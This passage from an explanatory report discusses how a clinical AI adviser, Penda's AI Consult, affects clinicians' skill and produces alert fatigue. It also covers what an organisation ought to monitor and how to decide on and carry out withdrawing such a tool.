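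People can also learn from using a tool. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers had learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning. That is probably part of the explanation, but missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse also triggered red alerts, so officers may partly have learned to record what the tool checked for. Taking the tool away for a while would have shown how much of the improvement lasted without it.

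*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who learned colonoscopy with AI detection to others who trained conventionally. Those trained with AI later got better results, but with only six doctors, the difference may come from the individuals rather than their training.

The evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI advice makes people better or worse at their jobs. The effect on skill seems to depend on what the tool leaves for the person to do. AI Consult comments after the officer has written something, so the officer still has to think of a diagnosis. A system that marks growths on the screen takes over the searching, which is the part of the skill that needs practice.

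### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people stop paying attention to warnings because there are too many, or too many useless ones. Raji and Liu cite research on sepsis warnings in which even a few bad predictions caused it.

Penda's designers found early in testing that acknowledging one red alert could set off another check of half-written notes, which produced another red alert. The model also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history that no officer in a busy clinic would have filled. The designers fixed the loop and made the threshold for missing history more lenient. They added the yellow bell for moderate problems so that these would not interrupt anyone. The green tick was there because officers otherwise sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

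The alerts remained frequent. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour. If the first check produces a red alert in 40% of visits, that is about two interruptions an hour, before any later checks. She found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. This suggests that advice can be tiring even when it is seldom wrong, and that designers who look only at accuracy will miss the problem.

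Pressure to respond to alerts can replace alert fatigue with a worse problem. After Penda began ranking officers by unresolved alerts, the most responsive tenth left almost none unresolved. Since roughly 4% of red alerts in the later trial contained poor advice, an officer who resolves every alert is probably following some of that advice or rewording the notes until the alert disappears. A manager who wants to rank officers would do better to count only the unresolved alerts that a reviewer thought the officer should have followed.

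### What to monitor, and when to stop

An organisation that keeps an adviser in use should go on measuring at least the following:

- How often staff override the advice, and how often they are right to. A colleague who doesn't know what the officer did can judge a random sample each month. This gives two separate figures, for good advice rejected and bad advice accepted. If 4% of alerts are bad, a sample of 50 will contain about two, so the second figure needs practice cases with planted errors.
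- Whether each type of alert predicts mistakes. At Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert for diagnosis and 21% of those that ended green. For tests ordered, the figures were 29% and 31%, so on this evidence that alert told officers nothing and mainly added to the interruptions.
- How well staff decide without the tool. Each quarter, a few randomly chosen people could work without it for a week, and reviewers could compare their errors with the baseline from before the launch.
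- Whether the cases or the model have changed. A small group that never has the tool makes this much easier. If errors rise in both groups, the cases have probably become harder. If they rise only among users, the cause is more likely to be the tool or the way people use it.
- How long each case takes. Officers with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit in the 2025 study, against 13.0 for the others, but both groups took 11 minutes in the later trial.

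Periods without the tool raise an ethical problem if the system keeps recording warnings that nobody sees. Penda reviewed two deaths during its rollout. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose officer was in the comparison group, and the silent system had logged several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose officer did have the tool. The system logged red alerts in that case too, but the pop-ups did not appear reliably at that early stage. Any organisation that runs a tool silently should decide beforehand whether someone will read the most serious warnings as they arrive. Where a missed warning could kill, it is safer to test unaided skill on old cases. The infant's death also shows that staff need to check that logged warnings appear on the screen.

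A hospital can most easily agree on the grounds for withdrawing the tool before the launch, when nobody has a success to defend. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an independent board received a report of every serious event within 48 hours and could recommend a pause or a stop. A hospital could give a similar power to one named person outside the team that bought the tool. Reasonable grounds for an immediate pause include serious harm that followed from the advice, or a new version that does worse than the old one on the same past cases. If users make clearly more errors than the comparison group, the hospital should withdraw the tool even if staff like it. Staff may well like it, since every user who answered the survey at Penda said that AI Consult had improved the care they gave.

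The lack of a proven benefit to patients is a weaker reason to stop using a tool. AI Consult cost 4 cents a patient, showed no sign of harm and improved the notes, so a clinic could sensibly keep it while looking for better evidence. A tool that added three and a half minutes to each visit would take more than an hour a day from an officer who sees 20 patients, and would be much harder to justify.

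Withdrawing a tool also needs a plan. In the hospital example, doctors who lost the tool went from 10 errors per 100 cases to 14, more than if they had never had it. Unless the tool is dangerous, the hospital should withdraw it from a few doctors at a time, give them practice on old cases first, and have a colleague check more of their decisions in the first weeks without it.
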